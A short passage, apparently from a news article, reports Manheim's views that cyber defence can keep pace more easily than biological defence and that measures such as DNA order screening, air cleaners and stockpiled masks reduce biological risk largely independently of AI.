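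He is more hopeful about computer attacks, where he thinks defence might keep up if people invest enough in it. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but no health service can distribute a vaccine that quickly. Biological defence might catch up in future, and some of it doesn't depend on a fast response. Air cleaners in public buildings would already be running on the day of an attack, and good masks would already be stockpiled.

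Manheim told Transformer that the vast majority of what people should do to reduce biological risk has "nothing to do with AI". Screening DNA orders is one example. Another advantage of such measures is that nobody needs to know how many people would try. If they cut the success rate to a tenth, the expected number of successful attacks also falls to a tenth, whether there would have been one attempt a year or a hundred.
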